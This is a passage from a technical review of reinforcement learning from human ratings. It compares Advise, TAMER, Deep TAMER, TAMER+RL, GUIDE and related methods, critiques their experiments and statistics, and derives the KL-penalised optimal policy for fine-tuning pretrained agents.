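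| Method | C = 1, L = 1 | C = 1, L = 0.1 | C = 0.8, L = 0.5 | C = 0.55, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.22 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| Feedback used in action choice | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.09 | −0.33 / 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.18 / 0.01 | −2.87 / −0.32 |
| Feedback added to reward | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.05 | −0.47 / 0.00 |

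With a rater who was right 55% of the time, Advise did about as well as an agent with no rater. With the same rater in Pac-Man, the other three methods did clearly worse than an agent with no rater. Using feedback in action choice beat Advise in Pac-Man when the rater was moderately good. For Advise, a rater who was always right but commented on one action in ten was about as useful as a rater who commented on half of the actions and was wrong a fifth of the time.

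The comparison favours Advise somewhat, because the researchers gave it the true value of C, while they tuned the other methods for a perfect rater and kept those settings for the imperfect ones. But the designer would also need to know the rater's accuracy to retune the other methods. In Pac-Man, converting each label into 1,000 points helped with the 80% rater but pushed the agent far below the baseline with the 55% rater. Adding feedback to the reward also produced the loops that the theory predicts. In Frogger, this happened whenever a label was worth more than 1 point.

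Griffith and colleagues then gave Advise the wrong value of C for a rater who was right 80% of the time. Setting C to 0.55 wasted most of the feedback, but setting it to 1.0 made the agent learn faster in both games. This is surprising because at C = 1 the algorithm treats a single label as conclusive. The rater commented on half of all actions, however, so later labels could often cancel a mistaken one. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can leave the agent with a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

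### DQN-TAMER: late answers, few answers, and a rater who leaves

Griffith and colleagues assumed that every label refers to the action just taken. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) dropped that assumption and simulated a rater who gives only +1 or −1, responds late, often not at all, and eventually stops responding.

DQN-TAMER trains two neural networks separately. One estimates Q-values from the environment reward, using a standard method called a deep Q-network (DQN). The other, H, predicts the person's feedback, as in TAMER. The networks meet only when the agent picks an action, which is the one with the highest value of

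α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

The weight α_h shrinks towards zero at every step, so the agent mostly follows the rater early in training and later relies on what it has learned from the environment reward. Setting α_h to zero from the start gives an ordinary DQN, and setting α_q to zero gives Deep TAMER, the neural-network version of TAMER. Because predicted feedback never enters the Q-values, it cannot spread through them in the way Knox and colleagues blamed for the collapse of their simulated car.

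In the simulations, 30% of labels arrived immediately, 60% arrived one step late and 10% two steps late. The learning algorithm was not given these figures and treated the three delays as equally likely. Arakawa and colleagues report that feedback could make existing algorithms worse than useless if they applied each label to the current step, whereas a rough guess at the delay was enough for DQN-TAMER.

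The main test was an 8 × 8 maze with the goal five squares from the start. The environment reward was −0.01 per step and +1 at the goal. In a shorter workshop version of the paper, Arakawa and colleagues show results for an agent that saw only the squares around it. The rater answered 20% of the time, with random delays, and left after 30 episodes. DQN-TAMER did better than both DQN and Deep TAMER, and stayed ahead after the rater left. The researchers saw similar results when they varied the rater's settings. The full paper also reports an advantage in Taxi, a game where the agent must pick up a passenger and then drive to a destination, so the right direction changes after the pickup.

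The simulated rater had one more fault, which the researchers did not vary. It gave +1 whenever the agent reduced its distance to the goal, counted in squares across and up, ignoring the maze's walls. An agent that correctly went around a wall could receive −1. This is the obstacle problem from the theory section, and it would happen at the same wall every time. The shrinking weight on the ratings limits the damage, because the agent eventually learns mainly from the environment reward.

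Arakawa and colleagues also built a small robot car that read a person's face through a camera while it explored a real maze. It counted a happy expression as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness as −1. The software confused positive and negative expressions about 15% of the time, but the car still learned a good policy. This was a demonstration, and they did not compare the car with one that received no feedback.

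*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, calls the improvement in the simulations slight. It also questions whether distance-based feedback represents human feedback, which is biased towards praise, depends on the agent's current policy and changes over time. The simulated feedback had none of these properties.

### Random errors average out, and repeated errors do not

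Griffith and colleagues argue that an agent with enough time will find the best action whenever L is above zero and C is not 0.5. Their argument requires rating errors to be independent of each other. A simple calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on that independence.

Two raters who are both right 80% of the time can affect learning differently. Suppose the first makes mistakes at random. A single label then has a 20% chance of misleading the agent about an action, but after 11 labels on the same action, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 1%. The second rater misunderstands part of the game, and judges a fifth of all actions wrongly every time and the rest correctly. After 11 labels on each action, the agent is still misled about a fifth of them. If this rater has called a good action "wrong" 11 times, the formula puts the chance that it is good at 1 in 4 million.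 Both raters have C = 0.8, so C cannot be used to distinguish them.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) treat rating errors as independent for simplicity, but note that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again.

Learning from scalar ratings also tolerates some random error. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) replaced a share of its simulated ratings with random ones. If that share is 10%, the average gap between a good clip and a bad one shrinks by 10%, but the good clip still scores higher on average. The agent needs more ratings to detect the smaller gap, and in the simulations it learned more slowly as the noise increased. Extra ratings would not help if a rater consistently gave the worse clip the higher score.

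A consistent rating error does no lasting harm if the learning rule cancels it, as COACH does when a rater scores everything too high by the same amount. Errors that change which action looks best are the ones to worry about. Errors that depend on the previous clip, such as contrast effects, need separate simulations.

Published tolerance limits vary widely, even for random mistakes. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) found significant harm once more than 50% of the feedback was wrong. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) found that a simulated button-pressing robot tolerated 10% mistaken comparisons but performed worse at 15%. That method starts from a prior reward, such as a rough reward written by a programmer, and uses comparisons to learn a correction to it. Even at 15%, it did better than methods that learned from comparisons alone, which suggests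 that a second source of reward can compensate for some rating error. The tasks and types of feedback differ too much for either figure to be a general limit.

### What happened when people replaced the program

Cederborg and colleagues tested policy shaping with 26 volunteers recruited on a university campus. The volunteers watched recorded Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A simulated rater labelled the same actions. Q-learning agents then played 1,000 games with each set of labels, and the algorithm assumed C = 0.7 throughout.

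The researchers expected people to do worse than the simulated rater, but people did better. On one board, agents averaged 426 points without feedback, 444 with the simulated rater and 462 with people. On the other, the averages were 354, 372 and 413.

The simulated rater did worse than people because of a systematic error. It compared each action with the choice of a single winning policy and marked any different action as bad, even if it was another good way to win. People accepted several ways of winning. Griffith and colleagues had avoided this problem by changing the games so that, where several actions were equally good, all but one lost 10 points. So a simulated rater can be less accurate than the people it stands in for, and a simulation doesn't necessarily give an upper limit on what human feedback can achieve.

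People also stayed silent at different times than the program did. They gave no label about 30% of the time, and Advise treats silence as no information. When Cederborg and colleagues counted silence as approval, the agents learned faster on both boards. But the recorded games were better than random play, and labelling every action "good" also worked better than labelling every action "bad". The agents may therefore have learned faster because people meant silence as approval, or just because approval was a good guess in these videos.

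The study's results are encouraging for policy shaping. An important limit is that everyone rated the same fixed recordings, so their standards could not change in response to an improving agent, as raters' standards seemed to in the virtual dog experiment.

### Labelling bad behaviour before anyone rates it

Another way to cope with imperfect ratings is to reduce the number needed. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that people spend much of their time rating an untrained agent's behavior as bad. Their method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), supplies those ratings automatically.

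SDP starts by having an agent act at random for 50,000 steps and labelling every step with the lowest reward the environment can give. It trains the human-reward model on these labels, so the model predicts low scores for aimless behaviour before anyone has rated anything. The agent then trains briefly on the same data. This changes its behaviour, so the first clips that people see differ from the ones already labelled. People then rate or compare clips as usual. SDP uses only the minimum value of the environment reward.

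Some of the automatic labels are wrong, all in the same direction, because random behaviour sometimes succeeds. In the corridor, every step earns −1 except the one that reaches the goal, so labelling every step −1 is wrong only for that step. The further away the goal is, the less often an agent moving at random reaches it, and the rarer the error. SDP therefore suits tasks in which random behaviour rarely succeeds. Muslimani and Taylor found little bias from the labels in their tasks.

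Adding SDP to four algorithms that learn from comparisons, each tested on nine simulated robot tasks, significantly improved either the speed of learning or the final result in 23 of the 36 combinations. It made no significant difference in the other 13. With scalar ratings on three walking and running tasks, an algorithm using SDP beat both the same algorithm without it and Deep TAMER, and with as few as 60 ratings it matched an agent trained on the true environment reward. However, the simulated raters added up the environment reward in each clip and reported the total without error. The results therefore show that SDP reduces the number of ratings needed, but not how well it tolerates errors in them.

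Sixteen people then took part in a study of two balancing tasks. Seven worked on one task and 12 on the other, including three who did both. They compared pairs of two-second clips instead of rating them. With only 40 or 48 comparisons per agent, SDP significantly improved learning speed or final performance on both tasks. On one of them, it did about as well with people as with the simulated rater. Twelve of the sixteen had a background in AI or machine learning, and the researchers told everyone what to look for, such as a pole that swings higher. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences by age, gender, education or computing background, but they could have detected only very large differences in groups this small.

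### How many algorithms researchers have tested on people

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* reports that researchers had tested fewer than half of proposed preference-based algorithms on people other than themselves. The figure comes from Muslimani and Taylor, who reviewed 45 studies of learning from comparisons published between 2012 and 2024. They list 22 studies with outside participants and 23 without, but one paper, by Metcalf and colleagues (2023), appears in both groups. If it belongs only with the 22, the share is exactly half (22 of 44).

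Only 41% of the studies with outside participants included non-experts, or about 9 of all 45 studies. Muslimani and Taylor found the studies through web searches and citations of two well-known papers. They excluded unpublished preprints, purely theoretical work and anything on large language models. The count therefore represents published work on robots and games reasonably well, but it covers comparisons and provides little evidence about scalar ratings.

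The shortage of human tests matters because most simulated raters base their ratings on the environment reward. Two clips with the same return get the same rating, apart from any noise the researcher adds. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* found that people often rated such clips differently. Some of those differences may be errors, and others may reflect things people care about that the environment reward omits. When a simulation uses the environment reward as the correct answer, both kinds of difference are treated as errors.

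## Experiments in which people trained new agents alongside a task reward

In experiments with people, the trainers react slowly, get distracted and differ widely in skill. Many of these experiments build on TAMER, which learns from human ratings alone. Later systems also learn from the environment reward.

### TAMER: ratings without a task reward

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, wanted to let people who can't program teach an agent. Their TAMER agent ignores any environment reward. It fits a human-reward model to the ratings and takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

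The rater watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. At each step with a key press, the software compares the press with the model's prediction and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. It does not change the model at steps without a press, because the rater may have stopped paying attention.

The agent never tries an action at random. Knox and Stone found that their tasks didn't require it, because if a rater keeps punishing an action, its predicted rating eventually falls below another action's, and the agent switches to that one. This doesn't work if the rater doesn't know about the best action.

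Late key presses are harder to deal with. In the Tetris version, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so raters could respond to each placement. In Mountain Car, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds and had taken several more actions by the time a rater reacted. Knox and Stone assumed that each press was aimed at a single step, and divided the credit among recent steps according to how likely each was to be the target. If a step began t₁ seconds before the press and ended t₀ seconds before it, its credit is

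c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from x = t₀ to x = t₁

where f is the assumed probability density of the rater's delay. The credits of all the steps add up to 1.

For Mountain Car, they treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because the rater could not have reacted to it yet. The step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The algorithm blends the descriptions of these three steps in these proportions, predicts a rating for the blend, and corrects the model by the difference between the prediction and the rating the person gave. Two of the three steps may get credit they don't deserve, but later presses will cover different combinations of steps.

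Nine people trained Tetris agents and 19 trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of the raters on each task could not program. In Tetris, after two practice runs, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by their third game. SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm that learns Q-values from the environment reward, cleared about 30 after hundreds of games. But most raters stopped giving feedback after the fifth game, saying they could not make the agent play any better. The best published Tetris program at the time cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games of practice without a rater.

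The Mountain Car results were closer. TAMER agents beat a well-tuned SARSA(λ) agent for the first five episodes, and then the two performed about equally. The four raters without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

Both experiments compared training on ratings with training on environment reward, so they don't measure the value of combining the two. They do give a reason to try it, since ratings produced a decent policy quickly and environment reward eventually produced the best Tetris policies.

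### Deep TAMER and the museum study

TAMER originally used a linear model, which adds up weighted features of the situation and works badly when the agent sees only a screen image. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a neural network, which they tested on the Atari game Bowling. Two successive screen images contain 51,200 numbers, too many to learn from in a few minutes of feedback. The researchers therefore trained part of the network in advance, on images from random play, to compress each pair of images into 100 numbers. They also stored every rating and reused it many times.

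Their assumed range of delays was much wider than TAMER's, with any delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds equally likely. At about 20 images per second, each rating was spread over about 76 images.

Nine people practised for 10 minutes and then each trained a Deep TAMER agent for 15. The average agent passed the raters' average score after 7 minutes, and six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. A rater evidently doesn't need to perform a task well to judge it. Two algorithms that learned from environment reward made no progress in 15 minutes. Five people also trained agents with the original TAMER, and those agents failed too. The comparison with TAMER is good evidence that Deep TAMER's neural network and stored ratings helped. But Deep TAMER, like TAMER, did not use the environment reward.

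Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015), in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, tested TAMER at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors (209 adults and 352 children) trained an agent to play the video game Infinite Mario. All of them saw their agent's performance. Some also saw the scores and ranks of family or friends training agents beside them, and some were told to use facial expressions as well as key presses, although the agent learned only from the key presses.

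Visitors who could see their companions' scores gave slightly more feedback (p = 0.05 in one comparison and 0.15 in the other). Li and colleagues also report that competition produced better agents, but the p-values for performance ranged from about 0.21 to 0.30, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The study is good evidence that untrained people, including children, can operate this kind of system. Every group used ratings and no agent learned from the game's own score, so the study doesn't show what either signal would add to the other.

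### TAMER+RL: eight ways to use a rater's model

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) compared eight ways for an agent learning from environment reward to also use a model of human reward. A person first trained a TAMER agent in Mountain Car. The researchers then froze the human-reward model that agent had learned and gave it to a new SARSA(λ) agent, which learned from the environment reward of −1 per step.

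The table describes the results when the agent's Q-values started low. "RL alone" is the better of two SARSA(λ) agents without a human-reward model.

| Method | How the agent uses the predicted rating | Total reward over 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Adds it to the Q-values only when choosing an action, with a fading weight | Best with both raters' models |
| Control sharing | Takes the action with the highest prediction some of the time, less and less often | Second best |
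| Reward shaping | Adds it to the environment reward, with a fading weight | Better than RL alone |
| Q augmentation | Adds it to the Q-values both when choosing and when learning, with a constant weight | Better than RL alone |
| Starting values | Trains the Q-values to match it before learning begins | Not consistently better than RL alone |
| Potential | Uses the highest prediction in each state as a potential | Little effect |
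| Extra action | Adds the option "do what the TAMER agent would do" | Better with one model, much worse with the other |
| Extra feature | Adds it to the agent's description of the situation | Worse than RL alone |

For the fading methods, the researchers multiplied the weight by 0.98 after every episode, so it halved in about 34 episodes and fell to 13% of its starting value after 100. From then on, the agent relied mostly on what it had learned from the environment reward.

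Knox and Stone give two reasons for the ranking. First, the best methods pushed the agent gently towards the rater's choices and gradually reduced this influence. Action biasing is gentler than control sharing because a high enough Q-value can outweigh the predicted rating, whereas control sharing bases each choice entirely on one or the other. Second, the weakest methods changed the structure or starting values of the Q-value estimates. The researchers had tuned the settings of SARSA(λ) for the original structure, so those settings may not have suited the altered ones.

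The potential's weak result matters for the theory of shaping. To build the potential, the researchers had to reduce the model to one number per state, which discards its ranking of the actions. They suggest that ratings mostly show which action is better in a given state, and little about which states are better to be in. The raters may also have adapted to TAMER, which did not use information about states.

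RL alone did better when its Q-values started at zero, while nearly all the combinations did better when the Q-values started at about −120. This is because the agent loses a point at every step in Mountain Car. If the estimates start at zero, any action the agent tries drops in value, and untried actions look better. When a rater's model steers the agent towards good actions, those actions therefore start to look bad, and the agent has to try all the others before it learns that they are worse. A good run scores about −120, so if the estimates start there, actions that lead to good runs rise in value and poor ones fall.

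The combination also seemed to improve the final result. After 1,000 episodes instead of 500, SARSA(λ) alone averaged −102.8 points per episode when its values started at zero and −98.8 when they started low, or about 103 and 99 steps to reach the top of the hill. Almost all the low-starting combinations that had beaten RL alone after 500 episodes also beat these averages, even though they had trained for half as long.

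The comparison with RL alone isolates the contribution of a human-reward model, because the learning algorithm and task are otherwise the same, but it covers very few people. Nineteen people had trained agents, and the researchers used the models of two of them, one whose agent had performed near the middle of the group and one whose agent had performed best. They ran each combination at least 30 times with each model, so the error bars measure how much results vary by chance between runs, not how much the benefit varies between raters. The researchers also tried four to six values for each method's main setting and reported the best, which an engineer working on a new task could not know in advance.

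### Learning from both signals at once

In 2012, Knox and Stone retested the four successful methods, this time across a range of weights and on a second task, cart pole. The agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point for each step the pole stays up. One of the two researchers trained the human-reward model for this task.

Action biasing and control sharing again did best, beating both RL alone and the TAMER agent on both tasks, in total reward and in performance at the end of the run. They also worked over a wider range of weights, so they are safer choices when a designer has to guess the weight. Reward shaping, even at its best weight, made no significant difference in cart pole. Knox and Stone concluded that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it interferes with learning Q-values. This agrees with the theory section,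 where guiding action choice had an advantage over adding to the reward.

In all of these tests, the person finished training the agent before it began learning from environment reward. Knox and Stone next let the person step in at any time. They knew of only one earlier agent that learned from both signals at once. That agent worked in a virtual kitchen, and its creators, Thomaz and Breazeal, had added people's ratings directly to the environment reward.

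Fading the weight on a person's ratings on a fixed schedule doesn't work if nobody knows when the ratings will come. A rater may step in at episode 20 and correct the agent's behaviour on only one side of the hill. The rater's influence should then be strong on that side and weak elsewhere, and it should fade once the rater stops.

To achieve this, the algorithm divides the task's states and actions into overlapping regions, and keeps a number called a trace for each region. During training, the trace of an active region rises, up to a maximum of 1. When nobody is training, all the traces shrink at every step. The weight on the predicted rating is then

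β = c × (e · f) / (sum of f)

where f lists how strongly the present situation belongs to each region, e lists the traces, and c is the maximum weight. In other words, β is c times the average trace of the regions the agent is now in.

In a simplified case with two regions, one has a trace of 1 because a person has just trained the agent there, and the other has a trace of 0. β is then 0.9c if the car's situation belongs 90% to the trained region, and 0.1c if it belongs 10% to it. With the experiment's settings, a region needed only five fully active training steps to reach a trace of 1.

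For action biasing in Mountain Car, c was 100. A difference of 1 between two predicted ratings could therefore add as much to an action's value as the total penalty for a good run, so just after training the agent almost always chose the action with the highest predicted rating. As the traces shrank, the Q-values gradually regained their influence on the agent's choices.

Knox and Stone started human training either at the first episode or after the agent had learned from environment reward for 20 episodes in Mountain Car or 25 in cart pole. By the later start, the agent's policy was much improved but still flawed. A session took about 8 minutes in Mountain Car and 15 in cart pole. One of the researchers did all the training, with three runs for each combination of method and starting time.

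Every version with a rater collected more reward than RL alone. The smallest gain relative to the uncertainty came from control sharing with a late start in cart pole, where the agent still earned almost twice as much as RL alone. But with three runs per condition, Knox and Stone could not establish statistical significance.

Training from the first episode produced the highest total reward, as one would expect, since the agent benefited for longer. The researchers also tested whether a rater who started late would have done better to erase what the agent had learned and begin again, by comparing the two groups over equally long periods starting when the rater began. The agents that had already learned before then did better in three of the four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, although the rater had trained them for fewer episodes. This is early evidence that ratings can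 build on an existing policy. But the rater had helped design the algorithm, so an ordinary user might not have done as well.

### GUIDE: a score for every step

The two TAMER+RL papers used ratings from three people in total. GUIDE used ratings from 50 adults who had no previous knowledge of the tasks or the algorithm. The researchers paid them $20 a session and told them only to assess how well the agent was doing.

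People rated the GUIDE agent by hovering a mouse over a window, so the software had a current score at every step. Zhang and colleagues say this let them handle the delay in people's reactions simply. TAMER has to estimate which step an isolated key press referred to, whereas GUIDE shifts the whole stream of scores back by a fixed second or two. Because GUIDE uses the same shift for everyone, scores from a person who reacts more slowly are attached to the wrong steps.

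GUIDE then combines the signals by plain addition:

r = r_human + r_env

Zhang and colleagues use reward shaping, with no weight to tune and no fading of the ratings' influence over time. They chose this method because it works with any standard learning algorithm, although it performed worse than action biasing in both TAMER+RL papers. They argue that treating ratings as values of actions, as TAMER does, makes it difficult to include the environment reward.

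Adding ratings to the environment reward could have encouraged the loops described in the theory section, especially as GUIDE uses a discount factor of 0.99. The mazes happen to prevent this because each step has a reward of −1 and the highest possible rating is +1, so the total for a step that doesn't reach the target is never above zero.

A neural network took over scoring from the person for the second ten minutes. To stop it from memorizing the person's scores, the researchers set aside one run in five to check its predictions.

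#### Three tasks and what the agents gained

In the bowling task, the agent chose where to release the ball and when and how to make it curve, and earned a point for each pin. In Find Treasure, it searched a maze and could see only the areas it had already explored. In Hide-and-Seek, it chased a programmed opponent through a maze. Maze episodes lasted at most 15 seconds. The agent learned from images in all three tasks.

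Zhang and colleagues built GUIDE on DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm for actions that vary continuously, and compared it with four alternatives:

- DDPG on environment reward alone
- SAC, another standard algorithm, also on environment reward alone
- Deep TAMER, adapted to continuous actions, with ratings alone
- in the two mazes, a detailed reward written by experts, which paid the agent for exploring until the target came into view and then for getting closer to it

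In bowling, all the methods compared did about equally well, possibly because the environment reward already arrived after every roll and left little for a rater to add. In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of DDPG alone and up to 50% higher than Deep TAMER's. GUIDE reached DDPG's final level in half the time.

The 30% and 50% figures may overstate the results for a typical rater. Zhang and colleagues plotted results separately for all 50 people and for the 15 who scored best on a set of cognitive tests, and they give these figures before discussing the average for everyone. For the full group, they report a lead of up to 40 points over Deep TAMER and an unquantified "large margin" over DDPG.

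The researchers think ratings helped by leading the agent to explore. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE agents in Find Treasure uncovered the maze faster than DDPG agents, but DDPG caught up later in training. This fits the idea that raters are most useful early, when the environment reward gives the agent little information. However, the comparison used only the 15 top-scoring raters.

Among these experiments, the comparison of GUIDE with DDPG is the best test of adding human reward, because the algorithm, tasks and training time were the same and many people took part. However, an average score of +0.5 per step would halve the penalty for each step in the maze, whatever the agent was doing, and this alone might change how it explores. A control group of agents that received constant scores, or scores from another person's session, would have shown how much of the gain depended on the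 raters' judgement.

The contribution of the second ten minutes is also unclear. Zhang and colleagues judged the network that replaced the rater by looking at its predictions for example runs. They did not compare it with continuing to train the agent on environment reward alone, so part of the later improvement might have happened without the network.

The lead over Deep TAMER is even harder to interpret. GUIDE's agents learned from the environment reward and from a score on a continuous scale at every step, while the Deep TAMER agents learned only from button ratings. Any of these differences could explain the result. GUIDE didn't test action biasing, so its success with adding rewards doesn't contradict Knox and Stone's ranking.

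Zhang and colleagues treat the expert-written reward as the upper limit for their method, GUIDE, and agents trained by the 15 top-scoring raters came close to that limit. There is little need for raters when an expert can write such a reward, so GUIDE is most useful for tasks where nobody can.

#### Who makes a good rater

Before training an agent, each participant took six short tests. They lined up a ball with a target by eye, clicked when the screen changed colour, and predicted where a moving ball would go. They also solved three kinds of spatial puzzle: recognizing a rotated shape, finding the piece that fits another, and matching a video of someone moving through a maze to the maze's map.

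People who ranked higher on the tests tended to train better agents (p = 0.001). The strength of this link is unknown, because the paper reports a correlation coefficient of 7.522, which is above the maximum possible value of 1. The rotation and fitting puzzles were the best predictors overall. Performance in Hide-and-Seek was also linked to reaction speed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to delay, since in a fast game a quick rater's scores are matched more accurately to the actions they refer to.

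If that is right, part of the difference between raters comes from the software. Measuring each person's reaction time and shifting their scores accordingly might help slower raters, and GUIDE's existing reaction test could provide that measurement. The explanation is tentative because, with six tests and several measures of performance, a few links will look significant by chance.

Differences between raters remained large, but in both mazes a larger share of the 50 people brought their agent up to any given level of success with GUIDE than with Deep TAMER.

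### Judging the last action or suggesting the next

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared rating an agent with telling it what to do. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning each trained a Mountain Car agent for one episode.

Ten students rated the agent's last action as right or wrong, which added 1 to the environment reward or subtracted 1 from it. The other ten pressed a key for left or right, and the agent took that action on its next step. Both groups could also do nothing. The researchers explained the best strategy to everyone beforehand. To deal with delay, they slowed the task so that each student had half a second per step to respond. Students could make this interval longer or shorter, and could stop when they thought the agent had learned or when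 they got tired.

The students who suggested actions gave input on more than twice as many steps as those who rated actions, and they used almost twice the share of their opportunities to respond. Bignold and colleagues report that these students' input was also more accurate, measured against the known best policy. The students were also more confident in their input and felt that the agent followed it better.

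The last of these findings is weak because its p-value was 0.1146, well above the usual limit of 0.05. Bignold and colleagues set their own limit at 0.1146, the value they had obtained, and justified it by the small number of participants. None of the three differences they tested in self-reported scores was significant at the 0.05 level.

The design also favoured suggestions because the agent carried them out at once, in view of the student. A rating only changed the agent's estimates, and the researchers had deliberately set the agent to learn slowly. Students who gave ratings may therefore have lost interest because nothing seemed to happen, and a faster-learning agent might have kept them engaged. The study cannot separate the effect of asking for a rating from the effect of using it as reward. A third group could have helped separate them by giving the same ratings to an agent that used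 them to choose actions.

The researchers also did not set out to measure which agents performed better. Suggestions also demand more of people than ratings do, because a person has to know the right action in advance. These students knew it because they had just been told. In a game like Atari Bowling, where most raters trained agents that could beat them, the raters' suggestions might have been worse than their ratings.

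### Tasks with a correct reward

In most of these experiments, the environment reward accurately measured what the researchers wanted, and the raters worked towards the same goal. In the TAMER studies, Knox and Stone told raters to aim for the highest environment reward. Under these conditions, ratings can speed up learning or help an agent out of a poor policy, but the reward has no mistake for them to correct. None of the experiments tested a faulty reward like the one in the boat race.

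The choice of method also matters if the environment reward is wrong. A TAMER+RL agent would gradually return to the faulty behaviour once people stopped correcting it. GUIDE, which simply adds the scores to the environment reward, would keep the correction as long as its network kept supplying scores, but it would also keep the raters' errors.

The tasks were also small. Mountain Car, which appears in four of these studies, has a state of just two numbers, the car's position and its speed. A person can see at a glance whether the car is accelerating in the right direction, and a standard algorithm can learn the task without help in a few hundred episodes. GUIDE's mazes were harder, but Zhang and colleagues call their tasks moderately complex, and a rater watching a 15-second search can still see almost at once whether the agent is making progress. When the consequences of an action take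 minutes or hours to appear, neither a one-second shift nor a four-second window will connect the rating to that action.

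## Further training of pretrained agents, in the laboratory and in deployed products

In most of the experiments above, people trained agents that had learned nothing beforehand. But a chatbot can already hold a conversation before anyone rates it, and a robot may have learned skills from demonstrations. Training on people's feedback then has to improve the agent without destroying these abilities.

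### What changes when the agent is already competent

A rater who watches an untrained agent spends much of the session marking aimless behaviour as bad, and SDP tries to save that effort. With a pretrained agent, the rater scores different sensible ways of doing the task, so fewer ratings may be enough. But an agent whose behaviour has settled rarely tries anything unusual, so raters may never see the behaviour they would have liked best.

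Pretraining also leaves the agent with Q-values that predict the old reward. Suppose an agent can reach a goal by a short route worth 7 points or a long one worth 5, and has learned both values correctly. A rater then starts adding 5 points each time the agent reaches the goal. The routes are now worth 12 and 10, so the short one is still better. But if the agent tries the long route first, it records 10 for that route and still has 7 stored for the short one. It then prefers the worse route until it tries the short one again.

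Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, observed this kind of unlearning in simulated robots. Their agents had learned from recorded data with an algorithm designed to underestimate the value of actions missing from the recordings. When the agents began to practise, poor actions earned more than the values stored for good ones, and performance fell. Performance recovered as the stored values rose to the correct scale. The reward had not changed, so this is only indirect evidence about ratings, but a generous rater would create the same gap between stored values and actual rewards. A harsh rater would create the opposite gap and push the agent towards untried actions, as happened in Mountain Car when Knox and Stone started the Q-values at zero.

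*Cal-QL* addresses the problem by preventing pretraining from pushing any value below what the policy in the recordings earned. It beat earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks. Another option, described in *Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2024), is to freeze the policy for the first 200 episodes and train only the value estimates. Live raters would then give feedback for 200 episodes without seeing any improvement. Action biasing avoids the problem because it does not change the stored values.

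The agent can also lose skills, because a neural network uses the same adjustable numbers in many situations, and practice in one can change behaviour in another. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) pretrained a simulated robot arm on the last two of four jobs, then trained it to do all four in a row. While learning the first two, it forgot the others, and it ended up no better than an arm trained from scratch. When the researchers also trained it to imitate its old policy on stored examples of the last two jobs, it completed all four in 80% of attempts.

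Wołczyk and colleagues found similar losses in the dungeon game NetHack, where the pretrained agent had learned by imitating a rule-based program and scored about 5,000 points. Further training on the game's score made it worse, but when that training included a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy, the agent scored more than 10,000. All these experiments used only environment reward. However, the researchers list slight changes in the reward among the common causes of such forgetting, and adding human ratings changes the reward.

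### The penalty for leaving the starting policy

The usual safeguard is a penalty that grows as the policy π moves away from the starting policy π₀. Designers commonly measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σₐ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. For a choice in a single state, the agent maximizes

J = Σₐ π(a)r(a) − β KL(π‖π₀)

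Here r(a) is the reward for action a, and β is the strength of the penalty. (In the earlier formulas β was the weight on the ratings. Here, a larger β means that the ratings change the agent less.)

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof of the solution. Since r(a) equals β ln exp(r(a)/β), both parts of J fit inside one logarithm:

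J = −β Σₐ π(a) ln[π(a) / (π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β))]

The expression π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) would be a policy if its values summed to 1. Dividing it by its sum over all the actions, Z, makes it one:

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Substituting this into J gives

J = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on π, so the agent can increase J only by shrinking the divergence from π*. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore

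π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β)

For example, a delivery robot takes a fast route with probability 0.7 and a careful route with probability 0.3. Raters dislike the fast route, and their converted ratings are 0.2 for fast and 0.8 for careful. With β = 0.5, the fast route has a weight of 0.7 × exp(0.4) = 1.04 and the careful route has a weight of 0.3 × exp(1.6) = 1.49. Dividing each weight by their sum gives new probabilities of about 0.41 for fast and 0.59 for careful.

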